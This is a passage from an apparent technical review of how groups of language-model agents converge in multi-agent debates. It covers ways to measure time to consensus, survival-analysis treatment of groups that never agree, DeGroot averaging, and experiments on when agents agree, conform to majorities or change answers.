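Another measure is the number of different answers still in use. In the naming games of *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), the typical run was down to three or fewer words within about 200 rounds, but only a minority of runs had a single word by round 400. Whether these groups count as fast therefore depends on whether one times the loss of variety or unanimity.

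The *halving time of disagreement* describes the speed of approach without requiring a group to finish:

T_half = min {t : s(t) ≤ s(0) / 2}

In the example, the spread starts at 0.28 and is below 0.14 by round 2. Halving times allow comparisons between groups that start with different amounts of disagreement, but a group can halve its disagreement quickly and then stop converging.

### Rounds, turns, tokens and seconds

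Suppose a group of five agents agrees after four rounds and a group of ten after three. The larger group is faster in rounds but slower in turns, taking 30 compared with 20. The gap is wider in tokens. If every message is 200 tokens long and each agent reads all the latest messages, including its own, the group of five reads and writes 24,000 tokens and the group of ten 66,000, because doubling the number of agents doubles both the number of readers and the number of messages each one reads. If agents receive the full transcript, the amount they read also grows each round.

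When all agents must finish a round before the next one starts, the slowest agent determines how long each round takes. Ruan and colleagues timed groups of three different models. On school mathematics, the groups needed 2.0 rounds on average, and the slowest model took 15 seconds per round. On competition mathematics, they needed 4.1 rounds, and the slowest model took 371 seconds per round. Multiplying these averages gives about half a minute for the easier problems and 25 minutes for the harder ones. The harder problems therefore took about twice as many rounds but about fifty times as many seconds.

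When agents meet in pairs, papers define a "round" differently. In Saab and Abdallah's games, each agent has at most one meeting per round, so ten agents have at most five meetings. Passaro and colleagues define a round as having as many meetings as there are agents, so ten agents would have ten. The same number of meetings can therefore take twice as many rounds in Saab and Abdallah's games.

Agents in the same group can also have different numbers of meetings per round. In one of the networks that Passaro and colleagues studied, about half the agents had four or five neighbors and a few *hubs* had 36 or more. An agent with k neighbors takes part in an average of 2k/⟨k⟩ meetings per round, where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of neighbors in the network, here 8.64. Hubs therefore average about 12.7 meetings per round, and the least connected agents about 1.0. In simulations based on GPT-4o's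 responses, hubs reached a given rate of successful meetings in about the same round as the least connected agents, or at most about 1.8 times as early, so they needed many more meetings to get there. This suggests that how well an agent coordinates depends mainly on how far the whole population has progressed toward consensus.

Comparisons with people raise the same problem. Shao replayed human discussions with agents and decided not to plot the two on the same time axis, because people's recorded answers changed with each message and the agents' changed once per round.

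Counting rounds is useful for studying how agents influence each other, since each round gives every agent one chance to respond to the others. Tokens and seconds measure how much computation and time a group uses to reach consensus. A paper that compares groups of different sizes should report both kinds of measure.

### Groups that never agree

Some groups will not have agreed when an experiment stops. For these *censored runs*, the researcher knows only that the time to consensus is longer than the experiment's time limit. It may be infinite, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which describes groups that keep disagreeing however long they talk.

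Runs that fail to reach consensus can outnumber those that succeed. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with, and no agent had any reason to prefer one number over another. A run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Only 41.6 percent of 600 runs ended with all agents on a valid number, and larger groups succeeded less often. Most of the failed runs were censored, meaning they reached the round limit before enough agents voted to stop. An average time to consensus based only on the successful runs would therefore leave out more than half of all runs. A group also counted as failing to agree if its agents all held the same number but didn't vote to stop.

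In an invented example, ten groups discuss a question for up to six rounds. Seven of them agree, in rounds 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and three have not agreed by the end. The mean time to consensus for the seven that agree is 19/7, or about 2.7 rounds.

This figure excludes the three slowest groups and depends on the limit. With a limit of three rounds, only the first five groups would have finished, and their mean would be 1.8, so the groups would look faster just because the experimenter stopped earlier.

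Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends before all the patients have recovered or died, and their standard solution is the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*. It tracks S(t), the share of groups that have not yet agreed after round t:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Here nₜ is the number of groups still disagreeing and under observation at the start of round t, and dₜ is the number that agree in that round. The fraction dₜ/nₜ is the *hazard*, the chance that a group agrees in round t if it hasn't already. In the example, S(1) = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, S(2) = 0.8 × (1 − 2/8) = 0.6 and S(3) = 0.6 × (1 − 1/6) = 0.5. The median time to consensus is the first round in which S(t) is 0.5 or less, which is round 3. It would still be 3 with a limit of three rounds.

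When every censored run lasts until the same limit, S(t) is the share of groups that still disagree. The formula becomes useful when some runs end early, because it counts those groups until their runs end and then leaves them out. Suppose a technical fault ended one of the three disagreeing groups after round 2. Five groups would remain for round 3, and S(3) would be 0.6 × (1 − 1/5) = 0.48.

If fewer than half the groups agree, there is no median to report. The *restricted mean* is still available. It is the average number of rounds that a group spends without consensus, up to the limit, and equals the area under the curve of S(t):

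1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 3.7 rounds

Here you can get the same result by counting each unfinished group as 6, since (19 + 18)/10 = 3.7. The restricted mean must always be reported with its limit, and only results with the same limit are comparable.

The choice of average can reverse a comparison. Suppose that four of ten other groups agree in round 1 and six never agree. Their mean over finished runs is 1.0, faster than the earlier groups' 2.7, but their restricted mean is 4.0, slower than the earlier groups' 3.7. The mean over finished runs makes them look faster because it leaves out the six groups that never agree.

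An average time to consensus can leave out groups that never agree. In Shao's data, groups running DeepSeek took an average of 4.4 rounds to reach a shared answer in chat mode and 2.3 in reasoning mode. However, only 62.0 percent of the chat groups ever shared an answer during the discussion, compared with 95.3 percent of the reasoning groups. If the averages cover only groups that agreed, they omit more than a third of the chat groups. Shao also reports the share of groups that had agreed by each round, which avoids this problem. That share was 26.7 percent for chat and 76.0 percent for reasoning by round 2, and 42.0 and 92.3 percent by round 3. The median time is therefore at most 2 rounds for reasoning and more than 3 for chat.

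Measured time to consensus also depends on when the experimenter collects answers. When Shao asked the agents for a final answer after the discussion, 86.0 percent of the chat groups were unanimous. So at least 24 percent of the groups agreed at the end without having agreed in any earlier round, and a measure that covers only the discussion would count them as censored.

Kaplan–Meier estimates assume that censored groups would have gone on to agree at the same rate as the groups that remained. This is reasonable for random technical faults, but less so if runs fail because their transcripts have become too long, since long transcripts come from groups that keep disagreeing. The assumption is also doubtful when a stopping rule ends discussions that seem hopeless. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) separates runs that its rule ended as "no-consensus" from runs still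 undecided at the limit. Treating the "no-consensus" runs as ordinary censored runs would overstate how many groups would have agreed given more time.

Experimenters can also use the hazard to compare conditions. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for single agents, by timing when an agent first takes an action that ends a task of up to 20 steps. Its model is

log [h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = αₜ + Xβ

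where h(t) is the hazard at step t, αₜ lets the hazard differ from step to step, X describes the experimental condition, and β measures the effect of that condition. The same equation would work for groups, with consensus in place of the action. A positive β for a friendlier prompt, say, would mean that groups which still disagree are more likely to agree in the next round if they have that prompt.

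### Correct and wrong consensus

A group that agrees on a wrong answer differs from one that hasn't yet reached the right answer, because its discussion may be over. Statisticians call agreement on the right answer and agreement on a wrong one *competing outcomes*, because a group that reaches one first can no longer reach the other first.

In the example, let one of the two groups that agree in round 1 be wrong, along with the group that agrees in round 4. The *cumulative incidence* of an outcome is the share of all groups that have reached it by a given round. For outcome k, either correct or wrong consensus, it is

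Fₖ(t) = S(0) × dₖ(1)/n₁ + S(1) × dₖ(2)/n₂ + … + S(t − 1) × dₖ(t)/nₜ

where S(0) = 1 and dₖ(t) is the number of groups that reach outcome k in round t. Each term multiplies the share of groups still disagreeing by the chance that such a group reaches outcome k next.

| Round | Still disagreeing at start | Agree correctly | Agree wrongly | S(t) | Cumulative correct | Cumulative wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
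| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

By round 6, 50% of the groups have agreed on the correct answer, 20% have agreed on a wrong one, and the remaining 30% have not agreed.

Mean times to consensus can mislead, because a late success raises the mean for correct groups even though it means another group reached the correct answer. The five correct groups agreed in rounds 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6, for a mean of 2.8, and the two wrong groups agreed in rounds 1 and 4, for a mean of 2.5. The lower mean for wrong groups might suggest that groups are drawn more quickly to wrong answers, but by the end of each round, at least as many groups had agreed correctly as wrongly, and from round 2 on, at least twice as many had.

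A Kaplan–Meier estimate of correct consensus should also not treat groups that agreed on a wrong answer as censored, because that assumes they could still reach a first agreement on the right answer. In the example, this method would put correct consensus at 58 percent instead of 50 percent, and wrong consensus at 28 percent. Together these make up 86 percent of the groups, although only 70 percent agreed.

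The researcher also has to decide in advance whether to count a group's first agreement or the one it settles on. A group may agree on a wrong answer in round 2 and move together to the right one in round 4, so depending on this choice, it is recorded as reaching a wrong consensus in round 2 or a correct one in round 4. To compare true claims with false ones, the researcher can calculate these curves separately for each type, using the same limit for both.

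### How fast disagreement shrinks

DeGroot's averaging model predicts how fast a group should agree and what opinion it should settle on. Yazici and colleagues tested both predictions with networks of 20 agents that talked for 80 rounds. The agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and discussed one of eight topics, including euthanasia, remote work and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo. Each agent started with a random opinion (for, neutral or against) and argued for it in its first message. After that, it read its own last message and those of its neighbors. In most runs, an agent had about three to seven neighbors.

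The researchers also prompted "self-confident" agents to put a weight of 0.8 on their own previous opinion and "open-minded" agents to put 0.6, with the rest divided equally among their neighbors in both cases. These instructions specified all the DeGroot weights for every network.

The predicted speed depends on λ₂, the second-largest *eigenvalue* of the table of weights. In the earlier averaging example, the disagreement among agents A, B and C is a mixture of two patterns, one in which A differs from the other two and one in which B and C differ from each other. Each round of averaging multiplies the first pattern by 0.6 and the second by 0.4. The second soon becomes negligible, so the first determines how long agreement takes, and λ₂ is 0.6. In general, |λ₂| is the share of the slowest-fading pattern of disagreement that remains after each round. It is close to 1 when agents give little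 weight to others or when the network consists of groups that hardly talk to each other. It is 0 when a single round of averaging brings everyone to the same opinion.

If a share |λ₂| of the disagreement survives each round, the halving time is

t½ = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

This is about 3.1 rounds for λ₂ = 0.8 (0.693 / 0.223) and about 6.6 rounds for λ₂ = 0.9 (0.693 / 0.105), so a small increase in λ₂ can double the time a group needs.

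In the 50 Bitcoin discussions, the agents' disagreement, measured by standard deviation, fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1, closely following an exponential curve. Yazici and colleagues ran further discussions with self-confident weights between 0.65 and 0.9 to get a wider range of λ₂. The average halving times in 110 discussions closely matched the formula. Agents in denser networks, where λ₂ is usually smaller, also agreed faster and ended closer together.

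The formula did not explain the disagreement that remained. With λ₂ = 0.9, 80 rounds of averaging would reduce a spread of 0.4 to about 0.0001, so too few rounds cannot explain the final spread of 0.1. Some of it may be noise from the model that scored the messages. To reduce this noise, Yazici and colleagues averaged each agent's scores over the last ten rounds, and the mean final spread across 315 discussions on all topics was still 0.083. The spread would be the same if half the agents were one step above the other half on the seven-step scoring scale.

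The instructions about weights also contributed to the result. In 108 discussions, the researchers still described agents as self-confident or open-minded but left out the numerical weights, and the final spread doubled to 0.165. The halving times matched closely for agents that had been told how much to average, so the match partly reflects agents following instructions. It is less clear how well λ₂ predicts the speed of agents without such instructions.

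DeGroot's model did much worse at predicting which opinion the agents would reach. Its root-mean-square error was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers sorted final opinions into for, neutral and against, the model was right 32 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. With only for and against, it was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

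These tests were not ideal for the model because the average of 20 random starting opinions is usually close to neutral, so it made nearly the same prediction for every group. Yazici and colleagues got clearer evidence from another 150 discussions, which they started with a large majority on one side. Groups that began mostly against Bitcoin tended to stay against it, while groups that began mostly in favor could turn against it. On veganism, the tendency was toward being in favor instead. Averaging would have kept each group on the side of its initial majority.

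A shared bias could explain why the model predicted the speed of convergence but not the final credence. Suppose A, B and C average their credences as before, but each then lowers its credence by 0.02. The gaps between them shrink at the same rate as before, because subtracting the same amount from every credence doesn't change the gaps. But instead of settling at 0.6, the group's credence falls by 0.02 every round. The halving time measures only the gaps, so it cannot detect this *drift*, a movement of the whole group that its starting opinions do not explain.

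## Do the agents come to agree?

In some experiments nearly every group of agents ends up unanimous, and in others most groups never do, though the experiments' designs differ greatly. Batra and colleagues found that agents usually agreed, as did Shao. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) saw whole populations drift to one side of a philosophical question. But Berdoz and colleagues found that most groups failed to agree on a number, and in *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang (2026) reported that a round of discussion could even leave agents further apart.

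| Experiment | Task | Models | Agents | Length | What counts as agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batra and colleagues | 600 questions with fixed options or a numerical answer | Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-E4B | 3 | 12 rounds | All give the same answer |
| Shao | A logic puzzle with four cards | DeepSeek-V4-Flash in chat and reasoning modes, Qwen3-14B | 2 to 7 | Up to 25 messages | All choose the same cards |
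| Cau and colleagues | A statement about the Ship of Theseus | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | 140 | Up to 100 iterations | No fixed rule; shares of seven opinions |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Settling on a whole number from 0 to 50 | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B | 4, 8 or 16 | Up to 50 rounds | All hold the same starting number, and two thirds vote to stop |
| Wang and Yang | Medical questions with fixed options | Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B | 3 | 1 round | At least two give the same answer |

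### Groups that agree

The clearest evidence of agreement comes from the twelve-round discussions in MAD Bench, because they have a reflection control, in which agents answer again the same number of times without seeing one another's responses. Batra and colleagues found that, of the groups that disagreed in round 0, 98.9 percent were unanimous at the end with Qwen, 97.5 percent with Gemma and 93.8 percent with Llama. In the control, the figures were 36.8, 35.4 and 35.9 percent, so discussion raised the share of unanimous groups by roughly 60 percentage points.

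Most groups settled on their answers almost immediately. With Llama, 70 percent of the discussing groups never changed an answer after the first round, compared with 14 percent in the reflection control. The gap was smaller with Qwen (90 and 80 percent), whose copies changed their answers less often even when alone. Over five late rounds of discussion, the agents wrote about eight million tokens while their results changed by half a percentage point.

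The agents also moved toward agreement on questions with no right answer. With Qwen, discussion raised the share of unanimous groups by 37 points on moral trade-offs and 34 points on public policy, compared with 20 points on academic problems. It made almost no difference on clear moral norms, where the agents already agreed. These figures exclude groups with unreadable answers, so the percentages for discussion and reflection cover slightly different sets of groups, but that could hardly explain a gap of 60 points.

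Shao compared agents with people on the Wason selection task. Each participant sees four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must choose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The right choice is every card showing a vowel or an odd number, and most people get it wrong.

Shao took 100 group discussions from a public collection of text chats and created one agent for each participant. Each agent received that person's first answer, an instruction to argue from it, and a reminder of it on every turn. It saw neither the correct answer nor anything the people had written. Agents could speak or pass, and each gave a final answer. Only one of the 100 groups started out unanimous.

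How often the human groups agreed depends on how one counts people who took no part. About a fifth of the people never posted a message. The collection keeps their last recorded selection, so one silent person can stop a group from counting as unanimous. By this count, 24 percent of the groups agreed. The figure rises to 52 percent if one uses the answers people actually submitted, and to 57 percent if one ignores anyone who never posted.

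The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which everyone posted. The human groups agreed 51.1 percent of the time, while agents replaying the same groups agreed 85.2 percent of the time in chat mode and 95.6 percent in reasoning mode. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, and 45 groups is a small sample, but the 95 percent confidence intervals for the gaps (19 to 49 points and 30 to 59 points) are well above zero. A second comparison, based on submitted answers in 98 groups, gave nearly identical gaps.

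These results show that agents agreed more often than people. Shao warns that the two kinds of discussion have no common measure of time, so the results don't show whether agents also agreed faster.

Discussion explains much more of the agreement in chat mode than in reasoning mode. In chat mode, 87.0 percent of groups were unanimous when agents could read one another's messages, but only 31.0 percent were when Shao hid the messages. In reasoning mode, 91.0 percent of groups were unanimous even with the messages hidden, all of them on the correct answer. Those agents had apparently abandoned their assigned answers and solved the puzzle alone, so discussion could have raised that share by at most nine percentage points.

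Cau and colleagues had agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced, a question without a correct answer. Each agent held one of seven opinions, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Agents met in random pairs. One argued for its opinion, and the other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument and could shift its own opinion by one step. The populations started with opinions spread evenly, split between the extremes, or mostly at "strongly disagree".

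In almost every setting, the population came to agree with the statement. When opinions were evenly distributed at the start, the neutral and disagreeing ones soon disappeared. Some populations ended with everyone at "agree", while others kept a minority at "mildly agree". Some Mistral populations still had three levels of agreement after 100 iterations.

The populations drifted toward agreeing with whichever statement they received, whether it said that the ship stays the same or that it becomes different. These statements contradict each other, so the populations cannot have been settling on a shared view of the ship. A population could drift this way just because its agents share a tendency to say yes, and only a control in which agents exchange no messages would show how much the arguments added.

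The two models also reached agreement differently. Mistral agents were more likely to accept an argument when the speaker agreed more strongly with the statement, whereas Llama agents accepted almost anything. Cau and colleagues first attributed the result to agreeableness and sycophancy. The journal version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), argues instead that agents adopt their peers' views selectively. That reading fits the earlier Mistral results better than the Llama ones.

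### Groups that fail to agree

The number game of Berdoz and colleagues looks easier than any of these tasks. Each agent starts with a random number and reads every agent's proposal in each round. Its prompt includes instructions to look at what most agents are proposing and to help the group agree. The agents could all agree after one round by adopting the lowest starting number. Yet Berdoz and colleagues found a success rate of 41.6 percent even in runs without saboteurs (agents instructed to prevent agreement).

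The advice to follow the majority is often no help at first, because four agents drawing from 51 numbers all get different ones about 89 percent of the time. If they then all move at once, they may swap numbers instead of agreeing. Larger groups are more likely to start with a repeated number (about 93 percent of groups of 16 would have one), but valid agreement fell from 46.6 percent with four agents to 33.3 percent with 16. Berdoz and colleagues point to a similar decline in *AgentsNet* (2025), a set of coordination problems for networks of up to 100 agents.

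Wang and Yang's results are harder to reconcile with MAD Bench's, because the formats were nearly the same. Three copies of a model answered alone, read one another's responses and answered again. With Qwen2.5-72B, the share of questions on which no two agents gave the same answer rose from 0.4 to 15.2 percent on 500 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. On 499 questions with about seven or eight options each, it rose from 5.6 to 14.2 percent.

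The accuracy figures cast doubt on the first of these increases. On the four-option questions, the majority answer was correct 83.8 percent of the time when agents only voted and 84.2 percent after the debate. If 15.2 percent of the questions had no majority after the debate, at most 84.8 percent could have had a correct one. The majority would then have been correct about 99 percent of the time when there was one, which is hard to believe. Perhaps the program could not read some of the answers, or the two calculations treated missing majorities differently. Either way, the 15.2 percent is weak evidence that discussion made the agents disagree more.

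Wang and Yang also examined the reasoning of agents that gave the same answer. They split each response into steps, matched each step with the most similar one from another agent, and checked whether the two contradicted each other. On the four-option questions, debate cut the share of contradictory pairs from 10.4 to 3.5 percent. But the agents did not come to reason more alike, as the average similarity of the steps fell from 0.801 to 0.787 on those questions and from 0.801 to 0.769 on the other set. In the paper's example, three agents all recommend the drug atropine for a slow heartbeat but give three incompatible accounts of how it works.

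The drops in similarity are small, and the later figures leave out questions without a majority. When Wang and Yang filled in very unfavorable values for those questions, the overall alignment score was still lower for agents that had debated than for agents that had only voted, but contradictions rose instead of falling.

Shao found one case in which agents converged less than people did. In five classroom groups, 20 people discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. Those who had looked for jobs began with different opinions from those who had not, and most of this gap closed during the discussion. Agents replaying the discussions closed only a third to two thirds as much of the gap, depending on the prompt. With so few people and only one run per prompt, this is weak evidence that agents may hold assigned opinions more firmly when a question has no right answer.

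### What could reconcile the results?

The choice of model is the best-tested explanation for differences in how often agents agree, since several experiments changed the model and kept the task. In the number game, Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 67.4 percent of runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent, so the overall figure of 41.6 percent describes neither model well. *Beyond Single Models* (2025) had small models debate whether a user's request was ambiguous, with one model leading. The debates reached consensus 98.3 percent of the time when Mistral-7B led, but about two thirds of the time when Llama3-8B or Gemma2-9B did. In Wang and Yang's study, debates ended without a majority on 2 percent of questions with Llama-3.3-70B and on 14.2 percent with Qwen, which was tested on a larger sample from the same set.

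In Shao's replay, 65.7 percent of Qwen3-14B groups agreed, close to the model's 67.4 percent in the number game. The tasks are too different for this similarity to mean much, but it suggests that the optimistic and pessimistic results differ partly because they come from different models.

The prompt also affects how often agents agree. Berdoz and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B agents with no saboteurs among them. Removing a warning that saboteurs might be present raised valid agreement from 59.1 to 75.4 percent and halved the time agents took to converge. In Shao's replay, telling agents to argue from their assigned answers lowered agreement from 98.7 to 81.7 percent in chat mode.

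Wang and Yang tested a stricter format, in which agents had to support every claim with a named medical fact and say whether they accepted particular claims by the others. In this format, 0.4 percent of the four-option questions lacked a majority after debate, compared with 15.2 percent in the free format. The agents' reasoning also became more similar. Some of that similarity could come from the shared template, but most of the increase remained after Wang and Yang removed the template's labels. The problems in the free format were therefore not an unavoidable result of discussion.

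The number of options is a plausible explanation, but the support for it is only indirect. Three agents choosing at random would all match a quarter of the time if they had two options, and about once in 2,600 tries if they had 51 numbers to choose from. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), a study of strategic games, put each situation to a model five times and found that the answers matched more often when there were two possible actions than when the model had to choose a number. There was no communication between the five runs, so the result concerns agreement before discussion.

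A simpler version of the number game comes closer to a test. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had groups of 15 agents running Llama-3.2-3B exchange numbers for a fixed number of rounds. In one comparison without saboteurs, six of ten groups agreed, and all ten did when a filter removed the six highest and six lowest proposals before the agents saw them. The filter gave the agents fewer numbers to choose from, but it also brought those numbers closer together. Ten runs are also too few to measure the improvement well.

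Having many possible answers may matter less when the agents already favor one. A school mathematics problem can have any number as its answer, but agents that can solve it will all arrive at the same one. Most groups of Shao's reasoning agents even agreed without communicating. The number game has no such answer, but that alone doesn't rule out agreement, since the groups in Saab and Abdallah's naming games agreed on made-up words, at least for a time. A direct test would be to have agents play the number game twice, once as it stands and once with a factual question attached, such as how many states the United States has.

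Another possible explanation is the difference between exact and approximate agreement. *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (2023) found that agents negotiating over a number mostly moved to the average unless told to use another strategy. Suppose four agents start at 7, 18, 31 and 44 and all move to the average, 25. Berdoz and colleagues would not count this agreement as valid, because no agent started with 25. They prompt the agents to vote on whether they share one of the starting numbers, so a group at 25 should keep voting to continue until time runs out.

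Other experiments use a much looser definition of agreement. The populations that ended up divided between "agree" and "mildly agree" would fail a test of unanimity, as would many of Yazici and colleagues' networks. The high similarity scores in *The Social Laboratory* came from agents with different personas and no instruction to agree, but those agents did not have to choose the same option. None of these experiments isolates the effect of how agreement is defined. Researchers could do so with little extra work by scoring the same transcripts under both a strict and a loose definition.

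The required vote to stop may also have kept some groups from agreeing in the number game. Anand and Pappas required no vote and accepted any shared number, and between six and nine groups in ten agreed when there were no saboteurs, even though their model was smaller than both Qwen models. But they also told agents to move toward the bulk of the proposals, so the vote is only one of several differences. More time might also help a little. Seven groups in ten agreed with 10 rounds, eight with 20 and nine with 30, though these differences could easily be due to chance.

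Elsewhere, stopping rules have made little difference. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) found that groups needed similar numbers of rounds under different voting and consensus rules. Shao's runs normally ended once the agents had agreed for two consecutive rounds. Forcing every group to continue to the message limit barely changed the share that agreed (from 86 to 87 percent in chat mode and from 96 to 100 percent in reasoning mode). Neither result establishes whether the stopping rule mattered in the number game. Counting the timed-out runs in which all the agents held the same number would show how often the vote was the only obstacle.

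## What makes an agent change its answer?

Suppose an agent answers B, reads that three other agents answered D, and then switches to D. It may have found their reasons persuasive, gone along with the majority, or deferred to an agent that the prompt described as reliable. It may also have switched without being influenced by the others, since agents often give a different answer when asked again. The agent's own explanation is not enough to identify the cause, because the agent may choose D first and write its reasons afterwards. Experimenters therefore remove one possible influence at a time and count how many changes remain.

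### Changes that need no peers

Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o agents changed 37.0 percent of their answers to contested exam questions when they saw only their own earlier answer. They changed 46.9 percent when they also saw their peers' answers, and 50.6 percent when they saw their peers' reasoning as well. Attributing every change to the discussion would therefore greatly overstate its effect.

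The difference between 46.9 and 37.0 is the net result of changes in both directions, so it doesn't show how many agents were affected by their peers' answers. Of the 5,200 answers, 1,094 changed only when the agent saw its peers' answers, and 581 changed only when it did not. These two numbers would be about equal if peers' answers made no difference. The peers' answers therefore had an effect, but chance could still explain a good part of the 1,094.

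Chance also inflates the strict measure of conformity, which is the share of answers kept when alone that agents changed to a peer's answer when they could see it. Agents changed 960 of 3,277 such answers (29.3 percent). A test on harder science questions suggests that most of these changes were not due to chance. When the temperature was raised from 0 to 1, agents working alone changed 47 percent of their answers instead of 39 percent, but conformity stayed at 27 to 29 percent.

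Other models gave very different results on the same exam. When alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 percent of its contested answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 percent. The counts that Hao and colleagues report imply strict conformity rates of about 22 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 39 percent for Qwen3-Plus. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8 percent when it could see its peers' answers, so seeing them can make an agent less likely to change its own answer as well as more likely.

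### The pull of a majority

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven agents, each running a different model, judge whether short programs were correct. They first judged alone, then in each of three further rounds read one another's verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning from each peer, and judged again. On 291 programs with readable verdicts throughout, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent in one round and reached 99.3 percent by the third. On a slightly larger set of programs, 260 of 270 first-round changes (96.3 percent), excluding ties, went toward the verdict that most of the agent's peers had given.

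This result may not show conformity, because the initial majority was right about nine times in ten, and agents that corrected their mistakes alone would also have moved toward it. Shu therefore repeated the first round under three other conditions. In one, agents received no messages and took "a second careful look". In another, they saw their peers' real verdicts without the reasons. In the third, they saw verdicts from fabricated peers, each with a stock sentence of justification. Each fabricated verdict was "correct" with probability 0.82, whatever the program, to match the share of "correct" verdicts in the real round 0.

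| What agents received before judging again | Unanimous verdicts on the same 280 programs |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (round 0) | 43.2% |
| A request for a second look | 83.6% |
| Fabricated verdicts and stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Peers' real verdicts | 89.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% |

The second look alone produced about four fifths of the increase in unanimity. Agents changed between 10.4 and 11.8 percent of verdicts in each of the four conditions, so peers did not make them change more often, but they did affect which changes agents made. Agents reached unanimity on more programs when they saw real verdicts than when they only took a second look, and on fewer when they saw random verdicts.

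Shu also reports that 89.5 percent of the changes in the fabricated condition went toward the invented majority, and concludes that agents follow whatever majority they see. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if each of six invented verdicts is "correct" with probability 0.82, about 99 percent of the untied majorities will be "correct". The figure therefore mostly reflects switches from "incorrect" to "correct". Many agents might have made that switch without seeing other verdicts, since most of the programs were correct. A better test would use invented panels that favored each verdict equally often.

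The second look made a net 113 of 159 split panels unanimous (71 percent), whereas reflection alone made only about 36 percent of contested groups in MAD Bench unanimous. Having only two possible verdicts may have made agreement easier. The remaining programs were also easier than average, because Shu had to drop any program for which an agent's reply was unreadable. Of the programs dropped in the first round, 31.1 percent had started with a four-to-three split, compared with 3.7 percent of those that remained.

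Individual models differed widely. GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7 percent of its verdicts after reading real peers, while Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1 percent. The seven models ranked in almost the same order when the peers were fabricated. This ranking may not measure conformity, because a model that often changes its verdict without reading any peers would also rank high.

Hao and colleagues tested more directly how the number of peers giving an answer affects an agent. They took 250 cases in which an agent had answered wrongly and kept its answer when alone, then showed it four peers' answers without reasons. Agents gave the right answer 5.6 percent of the time when no peer was correct, 14.0 percent when one was, 61.2 percent when two were, and 89.2 percent when three were. The agents came close to simply adopting the most common answer, but they showed some ability to recognize the right one.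 With two correct peers, choosing at random between two equally popular answers would have made them right at most half the time, less than the observed 61.2 percent.

A larger majority can have less influence than a smaller one. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had scripted peers all give the same wrong answer to a question that the agent had just answered correctly, as the psychologist Solomon Asch did with people in the 1950s. With one peer, at most 10 percent of agents changed their answer. With three peers, 8 percent of agents running Qwen3.5-4B did so, as did 25 percent with Gemma-4-E4B, 39 percent with Qwen3.6-27B and 90 percent with Llama-3.1-8B. But with five peers, the share of Gemma agents that changed their answer fell from 25 percent to 8 percent.

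### Reasons the agent reads and reasons it writes

Hao and colleagues found 487 answers that agents kept both when alone and after seeing their peers' answers, but changed to a peer's answer after reading their peers' reasoning. These changes were no more likely to help than to harm. Agents went from wrong to right in 146 cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175.

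Batra and colleagues showed agents either only their peers' final answers or only their peers' reasoning, with the final-answer line removed. They then measured the change in the odds that an agent would choose a peer's answer over its own previous one. With Qwen3.5-9B, answers alone multiplied these odds by about 1.8 on average, and reasoning alone by about 3.7. On the logarithmic scale the researchers used, reasoning accounted for 69 percent of the combined effect for Qwen and 60 percent for Gemma. These shares probably overstate the influence of argument, because reasoning often makes its conclusion obvious even without the last line.

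Reasons seem much less important in Shu's experiment, but there was little disagreement left for them to resolve. With the real verdicts alone, only 29 of the 280 programs lacked unanimity. Adding reasons reduced that number to 17, raising unanimity by 4.3 points.

Hao and colleagues showed that a bad argument can still change an agent's answer. In their test, the invented peer gave the same wrong answer in four forms.

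| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that did not address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but mistaken argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The percentages show how often agents adopted the wrong answer in cases where GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. All three models adopted it most often when it came with a specific argument. Empty text that merely looked like reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely.

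After reading its peers' answers, an agent usually writes some reasoning before it answers. To test whether this reasoning produces the new answer, Batra and colleagues made agents answer before writing any of it. They looked only at cases where the agent's final answer differed from its previous one.

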